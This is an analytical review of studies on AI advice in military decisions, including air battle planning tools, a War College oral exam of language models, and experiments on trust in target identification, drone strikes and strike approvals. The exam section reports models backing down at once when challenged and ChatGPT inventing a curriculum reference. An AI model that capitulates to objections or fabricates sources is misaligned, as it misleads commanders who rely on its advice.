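The Air Force has continued the series in 2026 but has said less about quality. In May it ran a larger version, MASH, which linked three tools from different teams. The first categorised what appeared in the incoming data, the second matched forces to it and the third generated courses of action. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Captain Adam Sochia says a team using the tools completed five or six taskings in about the time one had taken a week earlier. Ohlund reported early signs of faster decisions but gave no error rates, because the analysis was still under way.

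Error rates matter more when tools are linked, because a mistake at the start affects every later step. If each of the three tools were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73% of the time.

Another DASH experiment followed in July. Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, again gives no validity figures. In it, Ohlund says the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to real command but harder to score, because competent judges may disagree about which plan is best.

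### The Army War College examination

Air battle management is mostly tactical, but the US Army War College has also tested AI on strategic questions. It gave four language models the oral examination that its senior officers take after their core courses. In February and March 2026, three faculty panels, with eight examiners in all, questioned ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 by voice (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026, *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*). Each model answered two or three questions from the official list, followed by impromptu ones. One question required the model to choose a region and explain how the United States should confront the most serious threat there. The examiners graded strategic thinking, communication and the use of course concepts, although the models had received no course materials.

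Claude Opus averaged 3.98 on a scale that runs to 4.33, equivalent to an A. ChatGPT and Grok averaged 3.38 and Gemini 3.28, all equivalent to a B+. Boyce and colleagues report that all four passed, but they base this on combined grades. The college requires students to earn at least a B in every category, and ChatGPT's scores included a B-, which the college counts as unsatisfactory.

Six of the eight examiners rated the models overall as average or better compared with graduating students. All eight knew they were examining AI. Their comments ranged from "among the best students I've seen in five years" to "barely passing". One examiner gave grades that averaged in the A range but rated the models below average to failing in the survey afterwards.

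Every model's answers got worse as the examination went on. Gemini's declined after 10 to 15 minutes, and by the third question its answers were repetitive and its voice was unrecognisable. By the 20-minute mark, Grok's answers had become short and robotic. The voice software may be partly responsible, since Gemini's speech and answers deteriorated together. A written version of the same examination would have helped to separate faults in the software from weaknesses in the models' answers.

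The models also tended to back down when challenged. Claude Opus agreed at once when an examiner questioned a planning error, and Grok did the same when the faculty called its answers too operational. Agreeing may have been correct in both cases, because the examiners were experts. But a commander who is wrong will also challenge good advice, and an adviser that accepts every objection could make an overconfident commander even more confident.

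Some answers were wrong. ChatGPT described an outdated acquisition process as current and invented a reference to the college's curriculum. Omissions are harder for a user to notice, because checking each line of a plan may not reveal them. Gemini described Chinese activities in detail but did not name China until an examiner pressed it. Boyce and colleagues also mention a separate wargaming exercise at the college in which an AI system failed to direct planners to Taiwan, a critical variable, because the scenario data did not include it.

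Boyce and colleagues accept that the examination tests whether students understand strategic frameworks, not how they would decide when the consequences are serious. The same is true for human students, but the college can also judge them by their decades of service.

### Causal reasoning in ten battles

*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis, 2026) compared three language models (ChatGPT-o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1) with six officers (two second lieutenants, two captains and two colonels) on ten battle scenarios. The researchers removed names, dates and places so that the models could not simply remember what had happened. The models and officers then answered the same series of questions, in which they assessed both sides, proposed opening strategies, responded to surprises such as a supply failure and explained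 the outcome.

The researchers marked the answers against a list of about 30 facts per scenario, such as the turning points of the battle. Precision is the share of a participant's scored statements that were correct, and recall is the share of the listed facts that the participant mentioned. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In the first scenario, ChatGPT-o3 gave 26 of the 30 facts and made three false statements, so its precision was 26/29, its recall 26/30 and its F1 score 0.88.

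| Participants | Mean F1 over ten scenarios | Typical time per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Colonels | 0.882 and 0.876 | about 1 hour |
| Captains | 0.893 and 0.860 | 1 hour 20 minutes to 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Second lieutenants | 0.849 and 0.847 | more than 2.5 hours |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.874 | under 1 minute |
| ChatGPT-o3 | 0.865 | about 2.5 minutes |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.806 | about 3 minutes |

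The two best models scored between the lieutenants and the colonels and took a small fraction of the time. Doumanas and colleagues also judged the reasoning, and found Claude 3.7 better than the officers at tracing indirect consequences but worse at reading terrain and at practical execution.

The scores are less reliable than they look. The researchers ran no significance tests, and with only six officers, the small differences may be due to chance. They also ran each model five times but scored only the fifth run. They say in one place that they chose that run because its reasoning was the most complete and coherent, and in another that they had decided in advance to use it. If the first explanation is right, the models effectively had five attempts while the officers had one.

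The scenarios came from a website for miniature wargames, and some of the supposedly historical battles never took place, such as a 1977 clash between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in northern Germany. Because that battle is fictional, a participant who matched its list of facts was agreeing with a game designer's story, and the models' failure to recognise it does not show that removing the names had worked.

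The score also depends more on explaining a battle than on choosing how to fight it. Doumanas and colleagues suggest that a language model could stand in temporarily if a commander were killed, but a test of explanation gives little support for that idea. Their proposal to combine officers and models is more plausible, because the two had different strengths. However, no officer in the study saw a model's answer, and in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people working with AI did worse on average than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

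### From a valid plan to a better decision

A valid plan is one that forces could carry out. A good decision also requires a sensible aim, correct facts and a choice among plans that might all work. The missile launch from the Vincennes was valid in this sense, because the ship had a suitable weapon and hit what it aimed at. A tool like those in DASH-2 would probably have recommended the same weapon, since it starts from a target someone has already identified.

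Even when the target is right, the value of better plans depends on how well people choose among them. Suppose a commander has three plans, as the human teams in DASH-2 did, and each has the 48% chance of being valid that people achieved in DASH-3. If the chances are independent, at least one plan is valid 86% of the time. Replacing them with three machine-written plans, each 97% likely to be valid, would raise the chance of choosing a valid plan by at most 14 percentage points for a commander who always recognises one, and by 49 points for a commander who picks at random. The software helps most when people cannot tell good plans from bad, but those people are also the least likely to catch the 3% of machine-written plans that are wrong.

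Offering several options is not always an advantage, either, and it did not help the physicians in the sepsis trial.

To find out whether machine-written plans improve decisions, researchers could compare the plans commanders choose at first with the plans they finally choose, and include a control group. Judges who do not know where the plans came from would score both choices. The Air Force could add this test to DASH with fairly little extra effort, because its crews already work both with and without the tools.

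## When people change their identification of a target

Researchers have already compared people's first and final choices in identifying an aircraft as friendly or hostile, a smaller decision than choosing a plan. Horowitz and Kahn ran the experiment in 2022 with members of the public in nine countries. Kahn and colleagues repeated it in May 2025 with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who become Army officers when they graduate.

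### One trial

Participants learn to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They do five practice trials without a time limit and find out after each one whether they were right. They then do ten real trials, five easier and five harder. In each, they see an aircraft with some features obscured and have 10 or 7 seconds to call it friendly or enemy. Some of the harder pictures hide one feature completely.

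Participants then get a short message saying that an AI algorithm or a human analyst has identified the aircraft as friendly or as an enemy. The message also says either that this adviser "has undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or that testing and training are still under way. Participants are reminded of their first choice and make a final one. In some trials, they are told instead that their team could not reach them, and their first choice stands.

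The researchers randomly chose the adviser, its description and whether its advice was correct, so the advice was right only about half the time, and an algorithm described as "extensively tested" was no more accurate than one described as unfinished. Participants did not know this. People who received no advice could not revise their answers, so the researchers could not measure how often people would have changed their minds without advice.

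### The survey in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative, except that those in Russia and China covered only city dwellers. People changed their answer in 23% of the trials with advice. They found the task very hard, averaging 2.65 correct answers in the five practice trials (53%), when guessing would give 50%.

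The survey's main question was how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. Horowitz and Kahn expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. They predicted that people who knew nothing about AI would distrust it, people who knew a little would rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot would fall in between. To test this, they measured knowledge of AI with an index from 0 to 1 that combined a two-question quiz, how much people had heard about AI, and their experience with programming and AI applications.

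Their statistical model fits the prediction. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice is 20% for people at the bottom of the index, rises to 25% in between, and falls to 16% at the top.

The rise is better supported than the fall. Three-quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31, nobody scored above 0.9, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly. The published coefficients put the peak at a score of about 0.42 and give 16% only at a score of 1, which nobody had. At 0.9 they give about 19%, hardly less than at the lowest scores. The decline is probably not just a product of the model, since the unadjusted averages also fall after peaking at a score of around 0.2. But the survey provides little evidence about real experts.

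The curve also counts every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it shows how much people relied on AI but not whether they relied on it too much. A more useful result from the survey is that, among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that replaced a wrong answer with a right one, rather than the reverse, rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. People who knew more about AI seem to have chosen better moments to switch, although they may simply have taken more care over the pictures.

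How often people switched also depended on their skill at the task. People who got every practice trial wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people who got them all right. The best scorers switched more often for an algorithm described as well tested (about 20%) than for one described as still in testing (16%), while the worst scorers switched at about the same rate for both. But when the adviser was described as a well-tested human analyst, people switched about 24% of the time however well they had done in practice.

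General trust in AI had a similar effect. The algorithm's description made a substantial difference to people whose trust was above the median and less of a difference to the others. This makes sense, because someone who doubts AI in general has little reason to care how much testing a particular algorithm has had.

### The West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the survey for a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points. The comparison group was the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table gives the main results.

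| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice trials right | 52% | 77% |
| Switched, all trials with advice | 23% | 14% |
| Switching rates in the paper's text: | | |
| – AI advice | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| – human advice | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| – adviser extensively tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| – adviser still being tested | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted estimate | 18.2% | 8.3% |
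| Rejected correct AI advice, as counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The switching rates in the text are about half the overall rates in the paper's tables, and Kahn and colleagues do not explain why. The switches after AI advice were probably divided by all the trials with advice, including those with a human adviser. This would explain why the civilians' rates for AI advice and human advice add up to 23.2%, almost exactly their overall rate. The cadets' rates fit a little less well, adding up to about 13% instead of 14%.

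If this is right, the true rates are about twice those in the text. Civilians would have switched about 24% of the time after AI advice, and cadets about 13%. Cadets would have switched about 17% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 9% when it was not. The ratios stay the same, so this doesn't change the finding that cadets responded to how well tested the adviser was said to be, while civilians hardly did.

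A similar problem affects the rates of following wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues counted cases only in the easier trials, where participants could check the answer against the guide. They report 143 cases in 1,592 trials for civilians and 20 in 516 for cadets. But the trial totals are about as large as the number of easier trials with any AI advice, right or wrong. Only about half of those trials can have involved wrong advice, which doubles the rates to about 18% for civilians and 8% for cadets.

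These rates are consistent with the paper's own regression, which uses only trials with wrong AI advice and adjusts for practice score, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. The estimated chance of following the wrong advice is 18.2% for civilians (95% confidence interval 15.0% to 21.3%) and 8.3% for cadets (4.4% to 12.1%). The cadets' rate is based on few cases, but the difference between the groups is statistically significant.

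The figures for rejecting correct advice are much less useful, because they probably include cases where cadets were right from the start and kept their answer after reading advice that agreed with them. The paper counts 229 rejections in the cadets' 516 trials, about 258 of which would have had correct advice. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets' first choices would have to have been wrong in at least 229 of those 258 trials, which is hardly possible for people who got 77% right in practice.

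A group that never changed an answer would score about 50% for algorithm aversion on this measure, even if all its first choices were right. Both groups' scores of about 45% are therefore unsurprising, and their similarity does not show that cadets refuse correct advice as often as civilians do. The same problem weakens the paper's other conclusion about aversion, that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice.

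### Whether training explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI gave the cadets better calibrated trust, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) makes the claim more firmly, but the experiment did not train anyone or test cadets before and after a course. Horowitz told the outlet that the result suggests training could be effective, and that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

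One reason to doubt this explanation is that the cadets were about as reluctant to follow human advice. They switched about half as often as civilians did, whether the advice came from a human analyst or an AI. If the cadets had learned something specific about the weaknesses of AI, we would expect the gap between cadets and civilians to be larger for AI advice. We would also expect this from their attitudes. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, by 6.9 percentage points, while among civilians agreement led by 26.6 points.

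The measure of AI background does not explain the result either. Cadets scored an average of 0.41 and civilians 0.25, which Kahn and colleagues take as a sign that cadets are further along the curve towards good calibration. But the fitted curve from the nine-country survey peaks at almost exactly 0.41, so it would predict that cadets switch more than civilians. This comparison is rough because the researchers changed the index's weights between the two papers. In the regression, AI background had no detectable relation to following wrong advice.

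A simpler explanation is that cadets could have switched less because they were better at the task, without knowing anything special about AI. If a person and an adviser err independently and there are only two possible answers, the adviser is more likely to be right when they disagree only if it is more accurate overall. The average civilian was right 52% of the time, so they should switch when an algorithm that is right 70% of the time disagrees with them. The average cadet was right 77% of the time, so they should keep their own answer.

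The evidence on how much skill mattered is mixed. In the nine-country survey, switching rates differed by a little over 7 percentage points between the worst and best practice scores. At that rate, the cadets' 25-point lead in practice would account for only about 2 points of the roughly 11-point gap. The gap in following wrong advice also remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores.

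Cadets also made more correct first choices, so they had more correct answers that they could change. If first choices in the real trials were as accurate as in the practice trials, civilians changed about 35% of their correct answers when the AI wrongly contradicted them, and cadets changed about 11%.

But five practice trials are a poor measure of skill. If all the civilians had guessed every time, their practice scores would still have had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, and the actual figure was 25. Most of the variation in their scores was therefore luck, so adjusting for those scores removes only part of the effect of real skill. The civilians also scored close to chance even though they had no time limit and got feedback after each answer, which suggests that many had not understood the task or were not trying very hard. Those who picked answers carelessly may also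 have changed them carelessly.

The samples also differ because the civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, while the cadets attended an American academy and answered in 2025, when chatbots had become familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that the time gap matters little because the pictures were the same and the average person's knowledge of AI has probably not changed much. Yet they also say that some of the cadets' higher scores on AI background are "undoubtedly" due to greater exposure to AI tools since 2022. A group of American students surveyed in the same month would have been a better comparison, and testing first-year cadets against final-year cadets would have shown more about the academy's teaching.

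The strongest evidence for good calibration is the cadets' response to stated testing. They switched more readily when the adviser was described as well tested, which is sensible, and the matched civilians hardly did so. This tendency may not come from military training, however, since the best scorers in the nine-country survey showed it in a weaker form. It also could not have made the cadets more accurate here, because the description was unrelated to the quality of the advice. Officers who pay attention to such descriptions will make better decisions only if the descriptions are true.

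The cadets' low rate of following wrong advice is probably real, but its cause is uncertain. Serving troops may also behave differently, although according to the abstract reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), Israeli military personnel also leaned towards rejecting advice.

### Simulated drone strikes

Another set of experiments found people much more willing to change their minds. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which participants controlled a simulated armed drone and had to kill enemies without harming civilians. The first used 135 students in a laboratory, and the second used 423 American adults online. None of the participants was chosen for military experience.

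In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. A tick on a photograph meant enemies and a tilde meant civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which one it had. They made a first choice and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot then gave its opinion, and they chose and rated their confidence again. Finally, they decided whether to fire a missile.

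The robot had no information about the photographs. Its software made it disagree with the participant in half of the trials, regardless of who was right. The robot warned participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. The researchers tried to make the stakes feel real by showing them pictures of children and of the damage from drone strikes, and by telling them that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths.

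| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| First choices right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final choices right when the robot had disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or withdraw when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

UC Merced's *Study* (2024), a news release from the researchers' university, says that accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, but leaves out that this applies only to the trials in which the robot disagreed. When the robot agreed, people almost always kept their answer, so accuracy hardly changed. Over all the trials, the loss was still large for advice that contained no information. Final accuracy was about 63% for the students and 53% for the online adults, down about 9 and 12 percentage points.

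If the students' first choices were about as accurate when the robot disagreed as they were overall, they reversed about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones in those trials. They therefore had some sense of when they were wrong, and were not following the robot blindly. The same calculation for the online adults gives 70% and 62%, which conflicts with the paper's finding that they too were less likely to reverse a correct answer. Either their first choices were unusually accurate when the robot disagreed, or one of the published figures is wrong.

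People in both experiments were more willing to change "enemy" to "ally" than the reverse. Holbrook and colleagues see this as a sign that participants took the task seriously and were reluctant to kill. So a machine's false "ally" label may be more persuasive than a false "enemy" label. Mistaking an enemy for an ally also led to deaths in this simulation, because enemies who survived went on to harm civilians.

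Holbrook and colleagues call the results overtrust and argue that participants might have noticed that a robot which disagreed half the time was faulty. That would have been hard, because the researchers never told participants whether an answer was right, and 12 trials are too few to judge an adviser by. Someone who is right 70% of the time has about a 12% chance of disagreeing with a perfect robot at least six times in 12, and someone who is guessing would disagree six times on average. The online adults rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, and switching was reasonable for anyone with those beliefs.

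People's mistake was to rate the robot as highly competent when they had never been able to check its work. Those who thought it more intelligent were more likely to reverse their answers. They may have rated it highly because it always agreed with them in the practice trial, and its confident explanation of the task may also have contributed.

### Why the results differ

The cadets' overall switching rate of 14% is not comparable with the 58% and 67% in the drone experiments, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only trials in which the robot disagreed, whereas the aircraft figures cover all trials with advice. Random advice on a question with two answers contradicts a person's first choice half the time. If people switched only when contradicted, cadets did so in about 28% of disagreements and the matched civilians in about 46%. On that assumption, the civilians were fairly close to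 the students in the drone experiments, and most of the remaining difference is between the cadets and everyone else.

Part of the remaining difference may depend on whether people could check the answer. In the easier aircraft trials, the picture showed enough for participants to match it against the guide. In the drone task, the symbol was gone by the time participants decided, and the photograph they could still look at was unmarked. But being able to check probably matters less than this comparison suggests. The harder aircraft trials in the nine-country survey, some of which hid a decisive feature, raised switching by only about 3 percentage points. Most civilians identified aircraft so poorly that the visible features may not have helped them much.

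The robot was also more insistent than a line of text. It thanked people who changed their minds, and repeated its disagreement with the others before they decided whether to fire. But Holbrook and colleagues tested several versions of the robot and found that the version made little difference. In the online experiment, people reversed 67.9% of their identifications when a humanlike robot disagreed, 68.9% when a talking machine did, and 65.1% when the machine showed only a text label during the trials. In the laboratory, a life-sized robot in the room was no more persuasive than a projection of it.

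Confidence probably explains more. Participants in the drone experiments rated their confidence in their first choices at about 55 out of 100 on average. Those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started at about 66, compared with about 49 for those who reversed it. After reversing, the students were no surer than before, and the online adults gained only about 4 points, so many people seem to have followed the robot while still doubting it. The aircraft experiments did not measure confidence in each answer, but in the nine-country survey people with better practice scores switched less, and the cadets had the best scores.

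If confidence determines whether people accept advice, the same officer could reject wrong advice about a clear picture and accept it about a blurred one. But confidence protects people only when it matches their accuracy. The crew of the Vincennes were wrongly confident that they were tracking an F-14, and they might have rejected correct advice as well.

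## Approving strikes and other moral choices

An officer who knows that a building holds enemy fighters still has to decide whether to bomb it. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, forbids attacks on civilians and attacks on military targets where the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Officers have broad discretion in judging what is excessive, and the law never obliges them to strike. Advice about a strike therefore involves moral as well as factual questions, and people may treat it differently from advice on a technical question such as the shape of an aircraft's wing.

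### Strike approvals by Israeli personnel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a paper in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of a real decision-support system for military targeting and tested how it affected decisions to strike. According to the University of Haifa's project outline, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants judge intelligence about a target in a simulated scenario, and the intelligence comes from either AI or human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to the AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because they worried about the AI's limits and about who would answer for its mistakes.

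Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). More detailed information removed the difference. He adds that the researchers found no evidence of automation bias, and warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. Neither his account nor the study's abstract gives the size of the difference, so its practical importance is unclear.

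Some ethicists worry that officers will lean on machines to share responsibility for a bad outcome, a habit known as moral buffering. The result suggests that this is not the main influence, because if it were, officers should have found the machine most attractive when many civilians might die. But the experiments do not rule out moral buffering, since an intelligence officer can also take some of the blame, perhaps more convincingly than software can.

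### Approval and accuracy

The published descriptions do not mention people making a first choice before they got the information. The design does not need one, because it compares people who got the same kind of information from different sources. It measures how the source affects people's willingness to strike, but it cannot show whether anyone changed their choice or made a better one.

Suppose officers consider 100 proposed strikes, of which 70 are justified. With information from human officers, they approve 60 justified strikes and 20 unjustified ones. They also refuse 10 justified strikes, so they make 30 errors in total. With information from the machine, they approve only 70 strikes. If the 10 extra refusals are all of unjustified strikes, the errors fall to 20. If they are all of justified strikes, the errors rise to 40. If the officers refuse one in eight of both the justified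 and the unjustified strikes they would otherwise have approved, the errors rise to 35. Approvals drop by 10 in every case, so the drop alone doesn't show whether the officers made fewer errors. The count also treats all errors as equal, although most people would think it worse to bomb a family by mistake than to let a fighter escape.

*Black Box Warfare* calls the gap algorithmic aversion. That label fits only if participants trusted the machine less than it deserved, which a preference for human sources does not establish. Participants may have had sound reasons for their preference. An officer given a bare claim about a target might assume that a human analyst has looked at the context and would have mentioned anything odd, but not assume the same of software. Asking for more evidence before a strike that could kill many civilians is also sensible.

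It is similarly hard to rule out automation bias by comparing how people respond to human and machine information. If participants approved 95% of strikes based on human information and 90% based on a machine's, they would show a preference for humans while still approving nearly everything. To find out whether people catch a machine's mistakes, researchers have to include some mistakes and count how many go undetected.

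Men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, according to a reader's comment on Schneier's blog that cites the paper's tables. If the researchers assigned the sources at random, these traits should not distort the comparison between sources. But the differences do show that approval rates partly reflect how willing people are to use force, whatever the quality of the intelligence.

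A strong preference for human sources would not necessarily reduce the number of strikes. Shereshevsky illustrates the difference in scale by comparing a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. If officers approved 80% of the human list and only 60% of the AI list, they would authorise 80 strikes from the first and almost 11,000 from the second. An armed force might not have the weapons to carry them all out, but it would no longer be limited by the supply of targets.

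Shereshevsky fears that this will lead to great destruction without any breach of the law. As a remedy, he and Yuval Shany, another legal scholar, have explored a stricter rule for strikes that rely on decision-support systems, such as a presumption that a strike is illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Even without such a rule, the Israeli participants were most reluctant to act on the machine's information when the expected harm was high. Shereshevsky acknowledges that the proposal could encourage the defending side to place its forces among civilians.

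### What the explanations changed

According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion and made people evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. The reader's comment on Schneier's blog describes these features as three pieces of source data, shown with each strike scenario in the second experiment. This is a limited kind of explanation, because it gives the officer some of the evidence about the target but does not necessarily show how the software weighed it.

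Showing officers the evidence could still work, because they would have less need to judge it by its source. On this view, the preference for human analysts was never mainly a dislike of machines, and it disappeared once participants could judge the evidence itself.

However, the gap may have closed either because participants approved more strikes on the machine's information, or because they approved fewer on the human officers' information once they could see how limited it was. The abstract suggests the first explanation, but the result is compatible with both. If only the second experiment included the source data, as the comment indicates, the change could also reflect differences between the two experiments' participants.

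A small gap may also have remained. If each experiment included half of the 2,015 people, half of those saw each source, and everyone made one decision, the difference in approval rates would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The abstract's claim that explanations reduced the aversion is therefore safer than Shereshevsky's claim that more information eliminated the gap.

Whether the explanations helped depends on which strikes they led people to approve. In the example above, ten more approvals based on the machine's information would mean 10 fewer errors if all those strikes were justified and 10 more if none were. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations across many kinds of task, so we cannot assume they help here. Another reader at Schneier's blog adds that an officer who sees only some of the inputs cannot tell what the system has left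 out. The facts shown could all be accurate and make a persuasive case for a strike, but omit a school next door.

Researchers could test whether the machine's explanations improve people's judgment by planting a flaw in some of the source data, such as a phone location that is three weeks old. If the explanations helped, people would approve fewer of the flawed strikes and more of the sound ones. If people approved more of both, the explanations would only be making the machine more persuasive.

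### Australian cadets and labelled video

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an experiment at the Australian Defence Force Academy in which every decision had a right answer. The researchers recruited 81 cadets and trainee officers, most of them in their third year. Almost half had taken a university course in military ethics. The sessions ran in August and September 2024.

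Each participant played a gunner who protected a patrol from 500 metres away with a remote-controlled weapon. They watched 12 film clips, each about 20 seconds long, in which volunteers acted as the patrol and an unknown person. They aimed with a mouse and clicked to fire, or let the clip run to its end. Their orders were to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. They were told that civilians in the area also carried weapons, so a weapon alone did not make someone an enemy. For example, shooting was right if the person aimed a rifle at the patrol and wrong if they were holding a camera or phone.

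In one set of clips, the person wore civilian or military clothing and came out of a cabin carrying a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or woman walked past with a gun or a phone. The researchers also varied the on-screen labels, which imitated software that draws boxes around objects and names them. The labels were correct, incorrect or missing. Each set had 12 scenarios, one for each combination of these features.

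Dobos and colleagues then estimated how each feature affected the chance of a correct decision, separately for each set of clips and for higher and lower resolution. Whether the labels were right, wrong or absent had no statistically significant effect in any of the four models. What the person carried had a significant effect in three. In the clips of passers-by, participants also made more correct decisions about men than about women.

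The researchers suggest several reasons. They had told participants that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. People also tend to trust what they see for themselves over second-hand information, and to prefer familiar methods to new ones. Dobos and colleagues point out that both supporters and critics of such tools assume that soldiers will pay attention to them, but the study's results cast doubt on this assumption.

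But the experiment was too small to show that labels make no difference. For the higher-resolution cabin clips, a rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the odds of a correct decision with correct labels at between 0.6 and 2.3 times the odds with incorrect labels. People who were right 60% of the time with incorrect labels could have been right 78% of the time with correct ones, and the researchers might not have detected the difference. Labels had little room to improve decisions about the higher-resolution clips of passers-by, where the estimates imply that participants were right about 95% of the time.

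The estimates for the cabin clips are also odd. If they come from a logit model, the usual form for yes-or-no data, they imply that at higher resolution participants were right 93% of the time when the person held a rifle but only 29% of the time when the person held a camera. The trainee officers would then have shot about seven in ten people carrying a camera. That is possible, since someone walking towards a patrol in hostile territory may look threatening. But the numbers would be less surprising if the model for these clips had predicted whether participants fired, rather than whether they were right, with 93% firing at the rifle and 29% at the camera. In that case the result for the labels would mean very little, because a correct label should make people fire more often at a rifle and less often at a camera, and the two effects would cancel out. The estimates for the passers-by fit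 the published description better, because if that model had predicted shots, participants would have shot nearly everyone with a phone.

A label such as "rifle" is also a weak form of advice, because it names something the gunner can already see and does not recommend a decision. The Australian result is most relevant to software that highlights objects in a clear video feed. It is less relevant to a system that identifies a suspected commander from phone records, because no officer could check that identification by looking.

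### A robot's moral advice

*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) tested advice on a question that closer observation could not settle. In the study, 62 American military cadets spent three months of a strategy course in a simulated command post with an assistant that gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats. The assistant was a robot head with a human-like face for 41 randomly chosen cadets and a person for the other 21.

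Afterwards the cadets faced a wartime dilemma with five options. In one, all the soldiers died and all the civilians lived. In another, all the civilians died and all the soldiers lived. The other three were compromises. Sacrificing the civilians led to fewer total deaths, by about a million according to one cadet's explanation. The cadets first chose without advice. Their assistant then recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and they chose again. Finally, the same assistant recommended minimising civilian deaths, and they chose a third time.

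| | Robot adviser | Human adviser | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 41 | 21 | 62 |
| Changed after advice to minimise total deaths | 20 (49%) | 10 (48%) | 30 (48%) |
| Of these, changed again after the opposite advice | 18 | 10 | 28 |

The published test statistics imply that all but about one of the 30 moved towards the recommended option. Some cadets had chosen that option from the start and could not move closer to it, so more than 48% of those who initially disagreed with the advice moved towards it. This is a strong response compared with how often the West Point cadets switched their answers about aircraft, but here moving a single step along the scale was enough to count as a change, which is easier than reversing an answer.

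After the opposite advice, 34 of the 62 changed their choice, all towards protecting civilians. Sixteen of the original 30 ended where they had begun. In the whole study, only one cadet ended up more willing to sacrifice civilians than at the start, and about 19 ended up less willing, so nearly all of the other 14 must have moved past their original position towards protecting civilians. The paper treats these 14 as people who had integrated the first advice, to minimise total deaths, into a lasting new position, but nearly all of them had kept none of it.

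It is unclear how much of this movement the advice caused. No group reconsidered the dilemma without advice. The cadets also had to explain their later choices but not their first, and having to explain may have changed how they thought. The recommendations always came in the same order. Cadets may have returned to protecting civilians because the assistant told them to, or because they already preferred it and felt permitted to choose it once the advice changed. Giving half of them the recommendations in reverse order would have helped to separate these explanations.

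The nearly identical percentages are weak evidence that the robot and the human had the same effect. With only 21 cadets in the human group, the difference in how many changed has a margin of error of about 26 percentage points. One cadet in that group could not remember who the adviser was, which raises some doubt about how much three months of teamwork had meant to everyone.

In their explanations, several cadets advised by the robot rejected its moral authority, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Others moved towards its recommendation but gave their own reasons, usually that fewer people would die. Explicit deference never appeared in more than 8% of responses. After the advice to minimise total deaths, 49% of explanations mentioned reducing total deaths or completing the mission, and 33% mentioned a duty to protect civilians. After the opposite advice, the figures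 were 22% and 57%.

The advice seems to have worked mainly by drawing attention to one consideration at a time. That could correct a deliberation error if the cadet had overlooked the consideration, or cause one if it distracted the cadet from something equally important. The researchers recommend that moral advisers present competing values together, which would at least stop the choice from depending on which value came up last.

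### Trust, reasons and right answers

| | Israeli personnel | Australian cadets | American cadets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Approve a strike or not | Shoot or not | Divide deaths between soldiers and civilians |
| Trust in the adviser | Less willing to act on the system's information than on human officers' | Warned that labels could be wrong | Several distrusted the robot's morals |
| Reasons shown | Source data in one experiment | None, only labels | An aim, such as fewer total deaths |
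| First choice recorded | None mentioned | No | Yes |
| Agreed right answer | None mentioned | Yes | No |
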